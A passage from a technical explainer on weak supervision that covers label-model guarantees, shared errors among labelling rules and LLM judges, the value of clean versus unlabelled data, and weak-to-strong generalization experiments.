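For ε = 0.1 and 2,000 functions, the logarithm is 8.8 and the theorem requires about 313,000 items. This guarantee is weak, because the theorem already assumes that every accuracy lies between 80% and 90%. Guessing 85% for all of them, without any data, is never off by more than 0.05. Guaranteeing a smaller error than that takes about 1.35 million items, and an ε of 0.01 takes about 40 million. The guarantee for the end model is also loose. With ρ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the second term allows an excess loss of 0.37, while a classifier that gives both classes equal probability on every item has a loss of only 0.69.

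The proof needs 2,000 functions so that the votes determine the class of nearly every item, even while the estimated accuracies are still wrong. If each function covers at least 30% of items, an item gets 600 or more votes on average. A majority of 600 independent votes, each with 80% accuracy, is practically never wrong, so a plain majority vote would already produce nearly perfect labels in the theorem's setting.

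The experiments in the same paper are far from that setting. All four tasks involve finding facts in text, such as which genes interact.

| Task | Labelling functions | Items with a vote | Coverage | Overlap | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 40 | 2,030,000 | 29.4% | 1.4% | 0.15% |
| Genomics | 146 | 256,000 | 53.6% | 26.7% | 2.05% |
| Pharmacogenomics | 7 | 129,000 | 7.7% | 0.35% | 0.32% |
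| Diseases | 12 | 418,000 | 53.3% | 31.8% | 0.98% |

The seven pharmacogenomics functions together cover 7.7% of items, while the theorem requires each one to cover at least 30%. Ratner and colleagues still found that the label model helped when they compared it, on the first three tasks, with a script that ran the same functions in a fixed order and kept the first vote. With hand-designed features, the label model raised the F1 score by about 2.3 points on average. F1 combines the share of reported facts that are right with the share of right facts that the classifier finds. These comparisons support using a label model, but they don't test the 1/√n rate, which would require training at several dataset sizes.

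### Guarantees for a handful of rules

MeTaL comes with a theorem that doesn't need thousands of rules. The error in its estimated accuracies falls like 1/√n, and the constant depends on how far the rules are from guessing and how many pairs are independent. The excess loss of the end model is at most

γ + 4 × K × (error in the estimated accuracies)

where K is the number of possible labels and γ again stands for the end model's own training error. With two classes, the factor is 8. Since the loss in this theorem can't exceed 1, the bound says nothing until the combined error of the estimates is below 0.125.

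Fu and colleagues prove a similar result for FlyingSquid. With m independent rules that never abstain, the error of the estimates is at most proportional to √(m/n). They also prove that no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case, so a better label model can't beat the 1/√n rate. Their upper bound is divided by the fifth power of the smallest a value. Halving that value makes the bound 32 times as large, and offsetting the increase takes about 1,000 times as many items. The worked example suggests that weaker rules do require more items, but far fewer than the bound implies.

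FlyingSquid's bound on the end model's excess loss has an additional term for the mismatch between the label model's probabilities and the true ones. This mismatch, called *misspecification*, occurs when the label model's assumptions don't fit how the labels are actually produced. Unlike the other terms, this one doesn't shrink as n grows, so it belongs to the standing bias in the learning-curve formula.

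The bound is too loose to predict how much misspecification hurts a classifier. If a label model gave every review an 80% chance of being positive when the true chance was 60%, the extra term would be about 0.9, on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1. But a classifier trained on those labels would still make the best possible prediction for each review.

### Whether the premises hold

The 2016 theorem and the MeTaL theorem both require a correctly specified label model, votes that contain everything the features reveal about the true class, and training that brings the end model close to its lowest possible loss.

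The pharmacogenomics functions clearly violate the requirement of correct specification. More than one function votes on 0.35% of the items, and the votes conflict on 0.32%, which is about nine in ten of the shared items. Two independent functions with 80% accuracy would conflict on only 32% of the items they share, and seven such functions would conflict on 79% even if they all voted on every item. Probably some functions only vote for an interaction and others only vote against one, so they disagree whenever they vote on the same item. MeTaL can represent such functions, but like the 2016 model it assumes that a function is equally likely to be wrong on every item in a class. The recommendation rule in the film archive violates that assumption because it is more likely to be wrong on items that contain "cannot recommend".

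The premise about the votes is stranger. Most reviews on which only the praise rule votes are positive, but some are negative, such as "The book was wonderful. The film is not". The premise implies that the other words in these reviews give no further clue to which ones are positive. It also implies that if no rule votes on a review, such as "Two hours I will never get back", its text doesn't help to classify it at all.

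Ratner and colleagues need the premise because the label model gives the same probability to all reviews with the same votes. If the text adds no information about the class once the votes are known, that probability is correct for each of these reviews, and training on it is as good on average as training on the true classes. But then an end model that sees only the text can at most match the best prediction from the votes.

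MeTaL's end models outperformed its label model. Ratner and colleagues tested them on three tasks: classifying people and organisations in news text, classifying relations such as where someone lives, and sorting radiology reports by urgency. The end models were neural networks that started from pretrained word representations.

| Task | Training items | Label model | End model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
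| People and organisations | 62,547 | 75.2% | 82.2% | 7.0 points |
| Relations | 9,090 | 55.3% | 57.4% | 2.1 points |
| Radiology reports | 2,630 | 75.6% | 76.6% | 1.0 point |

So either the premise failed or the label model used the votes poorly. Counting the true classes for each combination of votes would show the best accuracy the votes allow, but that requires clean labels. A failed premise is the more natural explanation, since a few short programs are unlikely to capture everything a whole sentence reveals about a person's profession. If the premise did fail, the theorem doesn't explain the gains. An end model can still become better than its labels under a different assumption, that the rules' errors are random within each class.

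The gains rise with the number of training items, which Ratner and colleagues take as consistent with their theory. But the three tasks differ in their classes, rules and kinds of text, and any of those differences could produce the same ordering. The relations result is also uncertain, because the paper's main comparison gives 56.7% for that end model, which would reduce the gain to 1.4 points.

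A learning curve on a single task is better evidence. In the conference version of their paper, Ratner, Hancock and colleagues (2019) plot the end model's accuracy against the number of unlabelled items for a task involving the people and organisations in OntoNotes, a collection of annotated text. Accuracy rises along an axis marked at 5,000, 25,000 and 63,000 items. The task and the rules stay the same, so the improvement must come from the extra items. The curve doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better estimates of the rules' accuracies and how much from giving the end model more training data. It also covers too few sizes to distinguish 1/√n from a somewhat faster or slower rate.

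Other comparisons show that an end model doesn't always add much. Fu and colleagues report that FlyingSquid's end model had a higher F1 score than its label model on six of seven tasks, by 0.8 to 11.3 points. For finding commercials in television news, the rules used simple signs such as black frames, and the neural network learned subtler ones. On the seventh task, finding interviews with Bernie Sanders, the end model scored 1.1 points lower. One of the rules for that task used a face classifier trained on thousands of pictures of him, and the end model couldn't learn as much from the unlabelled video. In *Ontology-driven weak supervision for clinical entity classification in electronic health records*, which uses medical vocabularies as labelling functions, an end model built on the language model BioBERT added only 1.0 F1 point on average.

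The training premise is easiest to meet for logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum that standard methods reliably find. The neural networks in most of these experiments have no such guarantee. The premise also obscures part of the learning curve, because χ and γ include the error from training the end model on a limited number of items. The total excess error falls like 1/√n only if χ and γ fall at least that fast, and a large network may need far more items than the label model does.

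### What happens with 100 items

In *Losses over Labels*, Sam and Kolter (2022) compared label models on text datasets from the *WRENCH* benchmark. They trained the same kind of end model on labels from a majority vote, from MeTaL and from the triplet method, first with the full training set and then with only 100 unlabelled items. The table gives the end models' accuracy on the three two-class datasets. The triplet column is for the median version of the method.

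| Dataset | Unlabelled items | Majority vote | MeTaL | Triplet method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | all | 80.8% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| IMDb film reviews | 100 | 67.5% | 66.0% | 52.4% |
| Yelp reviews | all | 77.1% | 77.7% | 81.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 100 | 67.8% | 67.7% | 65.0% |
| YouTube comments | all | 92.9% | 91.0% | 90.6% |
| YouTube comments | 100 | 90.9% | 87.5% | 79.8% |

Every method loses accuracy with 100 items because the end model has so little to learn from. Comparing a method with the majority vote shows how much of the loss comes from the label model. On these datasets, the triplet method is on average 0.4 points better than the majority vote with all the data, but 9.7 points worse with 100 items. On the film reviews, it leaves the end model barely better than chance.

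Sam and Kolter think the likely cause is wrong estimates of the rules' accuracies, and the arithmetic above supports this. The IMDb rules overlap so rarely that a sample of 100 reviews contains, on average, about 12 that can be used to judge each rule. Majority vote doesn't use accuracy estimates, so these errors don't affect it.

The pattern has exceptions. The version of the triplet method that takes the mean reached 70.0% with 100 Yelp reviews, better than the majority vote. On a dataset of news topics, MeTaL's lead over the majority vote fell from 1.8 points with 100 items to 0.4 points with the full training set.

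Weighting the votes also helps more when the rules differ more in accuracy. In the original MeTaL experiments, end models trained on its labels averaged 71.8%, compared with 65.0% for a majority vote. On the three datasets in the table, the average difference between the two methods is zero when all the data is used. The largest gap in *Losses over Labels* is in distinguishing photographs of raccoons from those of rats, using labelling functions that are themselves trained to detect attributes such as colour. The majority vote led to 75.3% accuracy, and MeTaL to 94.9%.

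Sam and Kolter's own method trains the classifier to agree with the individual rules, without estimating their accuracies, and adds a penalty if the classifier ignores the words that the rules look for. With 100 items, the method had the highest accuracy on all the text datasets, including 69.6% on the film reviews. With all the data, MeTaL overtook it on the film reviews by 0.3 points. A keyword list already shows which words matter, so a classifier given this information directly has less to learn from unlabelled reviews.

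## Systematic label errors and the limit they set

Random label errors cancel because similar items mostly carry the right label. But the recommendation rule from the film archive is wrong almost every time a reviewer writes "cannot recommend", so most of these reviews carry the wrong label. Suppose they make up 3% of the archive, no other rule outvotes the mistake, and nothing else in their text indicates the right label. A sample of 100 reviews will contain about three with the phrase, and an end model trained on it may not learn the error. An end model trained on a million reviews will learn it, and its standing bias will be about 3 points higher than with clean labels.

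A label model identifies bad rules by comparing the rules' votes, using agreement as a sign of accuracy. It can miss systematic errors because rules that make the same mistake also agree.

### Two rules with the same blind spot

Rules A, B and C from the earlier example have accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60% and *a* values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. When their errors were independent, the average product of A's and B's votes was 0.24.

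Now suppose that A and B both count favourable words, so both misread sarcastic praise. Their accuracies are the same as before, but they are wrong together on 11% of reviews instead of 6%. They therefore agree on 72% of reviews instead of 62%, and their average product rises to 0.44. The products with C stay at 0.12 and 0.08. The triplet formula then gives

a(A)² = 0.44 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.66

so a(A) is 0.81 and A appears to be 91% accurate.

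| Rule | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 91% |
| B | 70% | 77% |
| C | 60% | 57% |

The formula rates C lower because C doesn't share the blind spot. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of reviews, so a larger archive only makes the engineer more certain of the 91%. In the extreme case, the engineer accidentally enters the same rule twice, and the formula rates both copies as perfect because they always agree.

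In this example the label model picks A's label either way, so the merged labels stay the same but their probabilities change. When all three rules agree, the label model gives the merged label a probability of 98%, but only 89% of these labels are correct. When A and B outvote C, the probability is 96%, and 79% are correct. An end model trained on these probabilities treats many sarcastic reviews almost as if they had clean labels.

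With more rules, inflated accuracy estimates can also change the labels. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) merged the verdicts of 11 to 20 language models acting as judges. Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes that the judges' errors are independent, beat a majority vote on three of six classification and preference datasets and lost on the other three, twice by 15 points. On PKU-BETTER, for instance, it was right 55.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the majority vote. Shared errors are a plausible cause of the losses, though the comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

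### A mistake common to all the rules

If every rule makes the same mistake, the votes don't reveal it through disagreement. Suppose that A, B and C all respond to a review's tone rather than its verdict on the film, and that the two match in 90% of reviews. The rules detect tone with 80%, 70% and 60% accuracy, and their errors about it are independent. The average products are then 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08, the same as for three independent rules that detect the verdict with those accuracies. The triplet formula returns 80%, 70% and 60%, which are the correct accuracies for tone. The true accuracies for the verdict are 74%, 66% and 58%.

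These two situations cannot be distinguished using any amount of unlabelled data, so the accuracies for the verdict are not identifiable. An end model that learned to recognise the tone perfectly would still get 10% of the verdicts wrong.

CARE, the method of Zhao and colleagues, is designed to separate the quality of an answer from other things that sway all the judges, such as its length. It can recover several shared factors from the scores, but it can't determine from the scores alone which one is quality. By default, it assumes that quality is the factor that explains the most shared variation. When that assumption seems doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings. On five of the six datasets, the most accurate method was a version of CARE. But on a preference dataset called SHP, one version reached 69.5% and the other only 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for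 the majority vote. An engineer without clean labels would not have known which version to trust.

Shared errors are common among language-model judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. They convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

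which gives about 3.5 for their ten. At the same correlation, the formula never reaches 5, however many judges one adds. Better judges were not more independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of the items, but they all erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, a majority vote of the three was right 68% of the time, while the judges averaged 71% individually.

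*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves a result about what happens as the number of judges grows without limit. In its example, each judge is better than chance, but in one class the judges tend to vote together, sometimes for the wrong label. A method that assumes the judges are independent treats a near-unanimous vote as overwhelming evidence, so it mislabels a constant share of items however many judges vote. If the method accounts for the pattern, its error goes to zero, because it can use near-unanimity itself as evidence of the class. Part of the limit therefore comes from the label model rather than the votes, but removing that part requires knowing how the judges behave in each class.

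### The parts of the error

Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, worked out how much of a label model's error remains with unlimited data. In their setting, m rules vote on every item, and d pairs of rules share errors that the label model ignores. No rule belongs to more than one pair, and the label model knows how common each class is. They measure error as the average of −ln(probability given to the true class), which is 0.69 for a label model that says 50% every time. It splits exactly into

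irreducible error − sampling noise + inference bias + parameter estimation error

The *irreducible error* is the uncertainty about the class that would remain even if one knew exactly how the votes behave. The *sampling noise* is the difference between how often each combination of votes occurs in the sample and how often it occurs in general. The *inference bias* is the error from multiplying the odds from different votes as if the rules erred independently. It equals the information that the two votes in a pair give about each other once the class is known. The *parameter estimation error* is the error from using the wrong accuracies.

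For A, B and C, with A and B sharing mistakes, the parts come out as follows when data is unlimited.

| Part of the error | Accuracies from clean labels | Accuracies from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible error | 0.471 | 0.471 |
| Sampling noise | 0 | 0 |
| Inference bias | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Parameter estimation error | 0 | 0.066 |
| Total | 0.506 | 0.572 |

Clean labels correct the accuracies but not the inference bias, because in both columns the label model still counts A and B as independent evidence.

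Chen and colleagues also bound the excess error, meaning everything above the irreducible part. With n clean labels, and leaving out terms that shrink faster than 1/n, it is at most

m/(2n) + inference bias

With n unlabelled items, it is at most

ε × (c₁d/m + c₂/√n + c₃d/(mn)) + c₄m/n + inference bias

ε is the largest amount by which the average product of a pair exceeds the product of its two *a* values. In the example, ε is 0.44 − 0.24 = 0.20. The constants c₁ to c₄ depend on how good the rules are. If no rules share errors, then d, ε and the inference bias are all zero, and both bounds fall to zero as n grows. If some rules share errors, the bound for clean labels falls to the inference bias, and the bound for unlabelled items falls to the inference bias plus ε × c₁d/m.

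The ratio d/m appears because the label model estimates each rule's accuracy using two other rules chosen at random. With many independent rules, the model seldom draws a pair that shares errors.

An upper bound can't prove that a limit exists, so Chen and colleagues add a lower bound. Its estimation part is above zero whenever at least one rule is unpaired. That part is far smaller than the upper bound, of order d²/m³ instead of d/m, so the theory establishes that some error remains but not how much. In a simulation with ten rules in five pairs, where the estimation part is zero, the error from unlabelled data still levelled off above the error from clean labels.

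### How many unlabelled items a clean label is worth

The *data value ratio* is the average number of unlabelled items needed to match one clean label. For n unlabelled items, it equals n divided by the smallest number of clean labels that gives an equally low error.

When the label model's assumptions hold, the errors from unlabelled data and from clean labels both shrink like 1/n, so the number of unlabelled items needed to match one clean label is constant. This ratio stayed below 5 in the simulations, so collecting more unlabelled items is cheaper than buying clean labels if each item is less than a fifth of the price of a clean label. When the assumptions fail, the error from unlabelled data stops falling, and a fixed number of clean labels matches any amount of unlabelled data. The ratio then grows in proportion to n.

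In the example with A, B and C, the estimation error from agreement can't fall below 0.066. With m = 3, m/(2n) reaches 0.066 at about 23 clean labels. One clean label is therefore worth more than 400 unlabelled reviews in an archive of 10,000 and more than 40,000 in an archive of a million.

### Taking the median

With more than three rules, the label model can estimate each accuracy in several ways, and only some of them involve a pair that shares errors. If we add a rule D that has an *a* value of 0.5 and errs independently of the others, the estimate of A's accuracy is 91% from B and C, 91% from B and D, and 80% from C and D. The disagreement shows that at least one estimate is wrong, but the median is still 91%.

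Chen and colleagues show that the median becomes correct with a few more rules. With ten rules, there are 36 ways to choose two helpers for A. Eight include A's partner B, which makes the estimate too high. If the other eight rules also form pairs, four choices are such a pair, which makes the estimate too low. The other 24 choices give correct estimates, and the median falls among them.

The proof requires at least six rules and fewer than (m − 1)(m − 2)/4 pairs that share errors. If each rule has at most one partner, the second requirement follows from the first. The proof also requires enough items to make the sampling error small relative to the distortion, on the order of 1/ε² for the weakest dependency. Under these conditions, the parameter estimation error goes to zero as n grows. The inference bias remains because the label model still counts partners' votes separately. A mistake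 common to all the rules also remains, since it affects every estimate alike.

### Twelve words and 40,000 film reviews

Chen and colleagues tested this on IMDb reviews, using 40,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each of their twelve rules looks for one word. "Love", "like", "good", "great", "best" and "excellent" count as positive, and "terrible", "worst", "bad", "better", "could" and "would" as negative. The rules never abstain, so a review without the word "excellent" gets a negative vote from that rule. They chose these words partly because the words were known to be predictive, and finding that out takes some labelled reviews.

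The scores are for the label model, without an end model. Clean labels served only to measure the accuracies of the twelve rules.

| Source of the accuracies | Reviews | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, averaged over triplets | 40,000 unlabelled | 64.81 |
| Agreement, median over triplets | 40,000 unlabelled | 68.12 |
| Clean labels | 40 | 64.70 |
| Clean labels | 80 | 67.65 |
| Clean labels | 120 | 68.92 |
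| Clean labels | 400 | 70.81 |
| Clean labels | 40,000 | 71.79 |

By 40,000 reviews, all three loss curves had flattened at clearly different levels. The median closed a little under half of the gap in F1. Chen and colleagues had expected it to fall short because real rules have many small dependencies rather than a few large ones.

Without the correction, the model trained on 40,000 unlabelled reviews had about the same F1 as one using 40 clean labels, so each label was equivalent to about 1,000 reviews. With the correction, matching the same reviews took 80 to 120 clean labels, or one label for every 330 to 500 reviews. So few labels suffice because they are used to estimate only twelve accuracies. Training a classifier on the text itself would take many more.

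### FlyingSquid's version of the limit

The bound that Fu and colleagues prove for FlyingSquid concerns the end model. Its misspecification term, the part that more data doesn't shrink, is

δ = 2 × √(2 × KL)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares the true probability of each class, given the text of a review, with the probability from the label model.

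This term covers both pairs of rules with shared errors and a single rule that fails on one kind of review, such as those with "cannot recommend", because the comparison takes the text into account. But nobody can compute δ without knowing the true probabilities. The square root also makes the bound very loose, so a divergence of only 0.02 allows an extra loss of 0.4.

Fu and colleagues point out that a richer label model can reduce δ but may need more data. One way to enrich the model is to include the dependencies between rules. *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (2019) presents a method for finding these dependencies from the votes alone. If the method finds some of the pairs of rules that share errors, the theory of Chen and colleagues predicts that the standing error will fall accordingly.

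Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021), in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, consider the KL term somewhat loose and derive a bound that grows with the strength of the dependencies a label model gets wrong. Their experiments suggest caution about modelling dependencies between rules. They wrote 135 rules for film reviews and 85 for telling professors' biographies from teachers', and used the true labels to find the strongest dependencies, such as "not worth" overruling "worth". Including the strongest 5 to 15 barely helped on the film reviews. Including more made the end model worse than ignoring them all, by up to 4 points of area under the ROC curve on one dataset and 8 on the other. This score measures how well a classifier ranks positive items above negative ones. They suspect that the rules were close to independent to begin with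 and that the more complex label models needed more data.

### A limit or a slow curve

A flat learning curve doesn't prove that a classifier has reached the limit set by its label errors. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes the final plateau from intermediate ones, after which performance improves again. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) reports that in cases of delayed generalization, known as grokking, the plateau can last up to a hundred or a thousand times as long as the phase before it. Yan and colleagues found that rescaling the input features sometimes turned a badly behaved curve into a normal one, so the cause may be the training set-up rather than the labels.

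The usual approach is to fit a power law plus a constant to the error rate and take the constant as the limit. *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* (2020) describes three regions of such a curve: near-guessing on small datasets, a steady power-law decline, and a plateau. The constant is hard to estimate until the data reach the plateau, because curves with different limits can look alike before then. For example, the invented curves 0.10 + 0.4 × n^(−0.2) and 0.344 × n^(−0.078) differ by less than half a percentage point between n = 1,000 and n = 100,000, yet the first has a limit of 10% and the second has no limit above zero.

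| Labelled reviews | Error with a limit | Error without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 20.1% |
| 10,000 | 16.3% | 16.8% |
| 100,000 | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| 100,000,000 | 11.0% | 8.2% |

Up to 100,000 reviews, the curves differ by at most half a point, which is less than the standard error on a test set of 2,500 reviews.

A better test is to train the same model on clean and on weak labels for the same reviews, at several training set sizes, so that only the labels differ at each size. If the task is merely hard, both error curves fall slowly and the gap between them shrinks. If the weak labels set a limit, the gap settles at a fixed value, as it did between the label models in the twelve-word experiment.

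That takes many clean labels, but checking only the label model takes far fewer. When A and B share mistakes, the label model is 98% confident on reviews where all three rules agree. If the engineer has 200 of those reviews labelled by hand, about 89% of the weak labels will be right, with a standard error of 2 points. In an archive of 100,000 reviews, the sampling error in the estimated accuracies is too small to explain the 9-point gap between confidence and accuracy, so collecting more reviews won't close it.

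The same check identifies the rules that track tone instead of verdict, which comparing votes cannot do. With these rules, the label model is 93% confident when all three agree, but about 85% of its labels are right.

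## When a classifier becomes better than its labels

The end models trained on MeTaL's labels were 1 to 7 points more accurate than the labels themselves. Averaging over many examples would explain this gain if the label errors were random. But a keyword rule's errors are determined by the words in a review, so whether an end model can correct them depends on how similar reviews are labelled.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) separates two effects. *Pseudolabel correction* means the end model is more accurate than the weak labels on items that have a weak label. *Coverage expansion* means it also does well on items where every rule abstained, such as "Two hours I will never get back". The paper treats the rules as the teacher and the end model as the student.

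Earlier error bounds account for neither effect. Suppose two rules label reviews that contain "incredible" or "horrible", covering 30% of reviews and mislabelling 20% of those. The formula that Lang and colleagues derive from FlyingSquid's bound allows the end model to be wrong on 64% of the covered reviews and all of the others, which is worse than random guessing.

### Mistakes with correctly labelled neighbours

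Call two reviews neighbours if they are similar, for instance if one paraphrases the other. For a set of reviews U, let N(U) be all the neighbours of its members. Now take two groups of reviews, A and B. B *expands* to A if every set U that makes up more than a share q of B satisfies

P(N(U) | A) > c × P(U | B)

If U contains some share of B, U's neighbours must contain more than c times that share of A. For pseudolabel correction, B is the set of correctly labelled reviews of one class and A is the set of wrongly labelled ones. The condition has to hold only for sets that the student could produce, which consist of the reviews in B that it labels correctly and whose neighbours it gives the same label.

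For example, twelve positive reviews might form two groups, one that praises the acting and one that mentions wanting to see the film again. Two reviews are neighbours exactly when they are in the same group. The wrong labels can be scattered over both groups or clustered in one.

| Wrong labels | Group | Labelled right | Labelled wrong | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Acting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
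| Scattered | See again | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Clustered | Acting | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Clustered | See again | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the student always gives neighbours the same label. In the scattered case, it fits the labels best by calling both groups positive. It then disagrees with two of the ten labels and is right about all twelve reviews, including the two without a label. In the clustered case, it can fit all ten labels by calling the second group negative, which makes it wrong about three reviews.

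In the scattered case, the four correctly labelled acting reviews are half of B, and their neighbours include half of A. The ratio is 1 for this group, for the other group and for both together, so the condition holds for any c below 1. In the clustered case, the eight correctly labelled reviews have no wrongly labelled neighbours, so the condition fails for every positive c.

Lang and colleagues prove that, within a class, a student that gives all neighbours the same label has an error on the covered items of at most

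disagreement with the weak labels + α × (1 − 3c/2)

where α is the share of weak labels that are wrong. The disagreement must not be too large, and students that sometimes treat neighbours differently incur an extra term. In the scattered case, with c close to 1, the bound is 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.5), or 10%, half the error of the labels. In the clustered case, it is 0 + 0.2, or 20%, so it promises no improvement. A second theorem covers items without labels, and its bound for the scattered case is close to zero.

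The student must also be unable to copy its teacher. Lang and colleagues show that their condition rules out students that can reproduce the weak label of every covered item. For example, a classifier based on word counts could put large weights on "incredible" and "horrible" and none on any other word. It would then repeat the two rules' mistakes and be unable to tell positive from negative among the remaining reviews.

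The number of reviews, n, doesn't appear in these bounds. Collecting more reviews brings the student closer to its best fit to the weak labels. That fit is more accurate than the labels if the wrong labels are scattered, but it reproduces the errors if they are clustered.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb reviews. They labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred in it more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" occurred more often. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers. The table shows the worst of five training runs.

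| True class | Measured c | Error of the rule | Student, covered reviews | Bound | Student, uncovered reviews | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 5% | 16% | 37% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 37% | 29% | 33% |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but made no net reduction in mistakes on positive ones, as expected from the bounds. Coverage expansion occurred in both classes. The measured values of c are probably too high, because finding the set with the smallest ratio is intractable and the search covered only classifiers from repeated training runs. Measuring c also requires the true classes, so the engineer can't use it to check an unlabelled archive.

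### Gain and misfit

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) gives a lower bound on the student's improvement over its teacher for tasks where the answer is a number. The *misfit* is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels. The *gain* is the teacher's average squared error minus the student's. Under the paper's conditions, the gain is at least as large as the misfit.

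Suppose four similar reviews all deserve a score of 8, and the teacher gives them 9, 8, 7 and 6. A student that has to give similar reviews the same score fits these labels best with 7.5.

| | Average squared difference |
|---|---|
| Teacher from truth | 1.5 |
| Student from truth | 0.25 |
| Student from teacher (misfit) | 1.25 |

The gain is 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25, which equals the misfit. If the teacher had given every review a 7, the student would have done the same, and both the misfit and the gain would be zero.

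The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. It treats the truth, the teacher and the student as three points and measures error as squared distance from the truth. The student is the point closest to the teacher among all the functions it can learn. If this set of functions contains the truth and is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, then the angle at the student is at least a right angle. The teacher's error is therefore at least the student's error plus the squared distance between student and teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that the set is convex under the common practice of training only a network's last, linear layer.

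With n weak labels, the guarantee has extra error terms that shrink like 1/n^(1/4). Another term depends on how closely the student could match the truth even with perfect labels, and more data does not remove it. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to the usual training loss for classifiers. It also replaces the convexity requirement by averaging k student models, which adds an error that vanishes as k grows.

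Charikar and colleagues found that gain and misfit were almost equal in experiments on artificial data and on predicting properties of molecules. But when they swapped the two models, giving the teacher the better representation of the data, the misfit equalled the student's loss of accuracy. Disagreement between teacher and student shows that one of them is better, but finding out which one requires clean labels.

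### The 2023 experiments with language models

The theory followed a set of experiments that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2023 as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model on clean labels, let it label new items, and trained a larger model on the results. For comparison, they trained the larger model on clean labels as well. The *performance gap recovered* is

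(student − teacher) / (student trained on clean labels − teacher)

It is 0% if the student only matches its teacher and 100% if weak labels are as good as clean ones.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% with a *confidence loss*, which trains the student on a blend of the weak label and its own current prediction. Students recovered much less when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

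These figures don't hold for every pair of models. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) repeated the set-up with GPT-2 as the teacher and Qwen-14B, an open model, as the student, using at most 10,000 weak labels per dataset.

| Dataset | Teacher | Student | Student with confidence loss | Student on clean labels | Gap recovered, without and with confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
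| SciQ (science questions) | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 93.4% | 46%, 61% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 89.9% | 4%, −11% |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 89.7% | 21%, 27% |

Replacing GPT-2 with a better teacher, Qwen-1.8B, made a large difference on BoolQ. The teacher's accuracy rose to 78.9%, and the accuracy of the student, trained without the confidence loss, rose to 80.9%.

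A student of this kind learns from more than the weak labels. Burns and colleagues suppose that the larger model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining and that the labels only have to indicate which task to perform. They call this a weakness of the analogy, since the pretraining text contains human answers to similar questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by training on labels from a teacher with 70% accuracy. It proposes that the gain comes from complementary knowledge, meaning that the two models have learned different things.

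### What happens as the weak labels multiply

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) varies the number of weak labels in a setting simple enough to analyse. Each artificial item contains noise and two clues to its class, and each clue can be easy or hard. The teacher is a linear model, which can't use the hard clues because they occur with opposite signs within the same class and cancel out. The student is a small neural network that can use both kinds.

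In their experiment, 40% of items have only easy clues, 30% have one easy clue and one hard clue, and 30% have only hard clues. The teacher can classify the first two groups correctly but has to guess on the third, so its accuracy can't exceed about 85%. After training on 5,000 clean labels, it reached 85.1%.

The student can improve on its teacher because some items have both easy and hard clues. The teacher uses the easy clue to label these items correctly, and the student can learn the hard clue from them. It can then classify items with only hard clues, half of which the teacher mislabels. Whether the student learned to do this depended on the number of weak labels.

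- With 75, the student memorized the noise in each item. It fitted every label, and its test accuracy stayed close to the teacher's.
- With 2,000, it still fitted the training labels faster than it improved on new items, but its test accuracy eventually passed the teacher's.
- With 20,000, it reached nearly perfect test accuracy early on, while still disagreeing with the teacher's wrong labels. With further training, it fitted more of those labels and its test accuracy fell.

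Oh and colleagues prove that the change from the first outcome to the second happens at a threshold. The number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the square of the share of mixed items, so halving that share quadruples the number of labels the student needs.

They prove that the student succeeds early in training at the largest size, but they only observe its later decline. Their explanation is that correctly labelled items hardly affect training once the student fits them well, so the remaining corrections come mostly from wrong labels and gradually undo what the student has learned about the hard clues. An engineer with a very large archive may therefore have to stop training early, and would need some clean labels to decide when.

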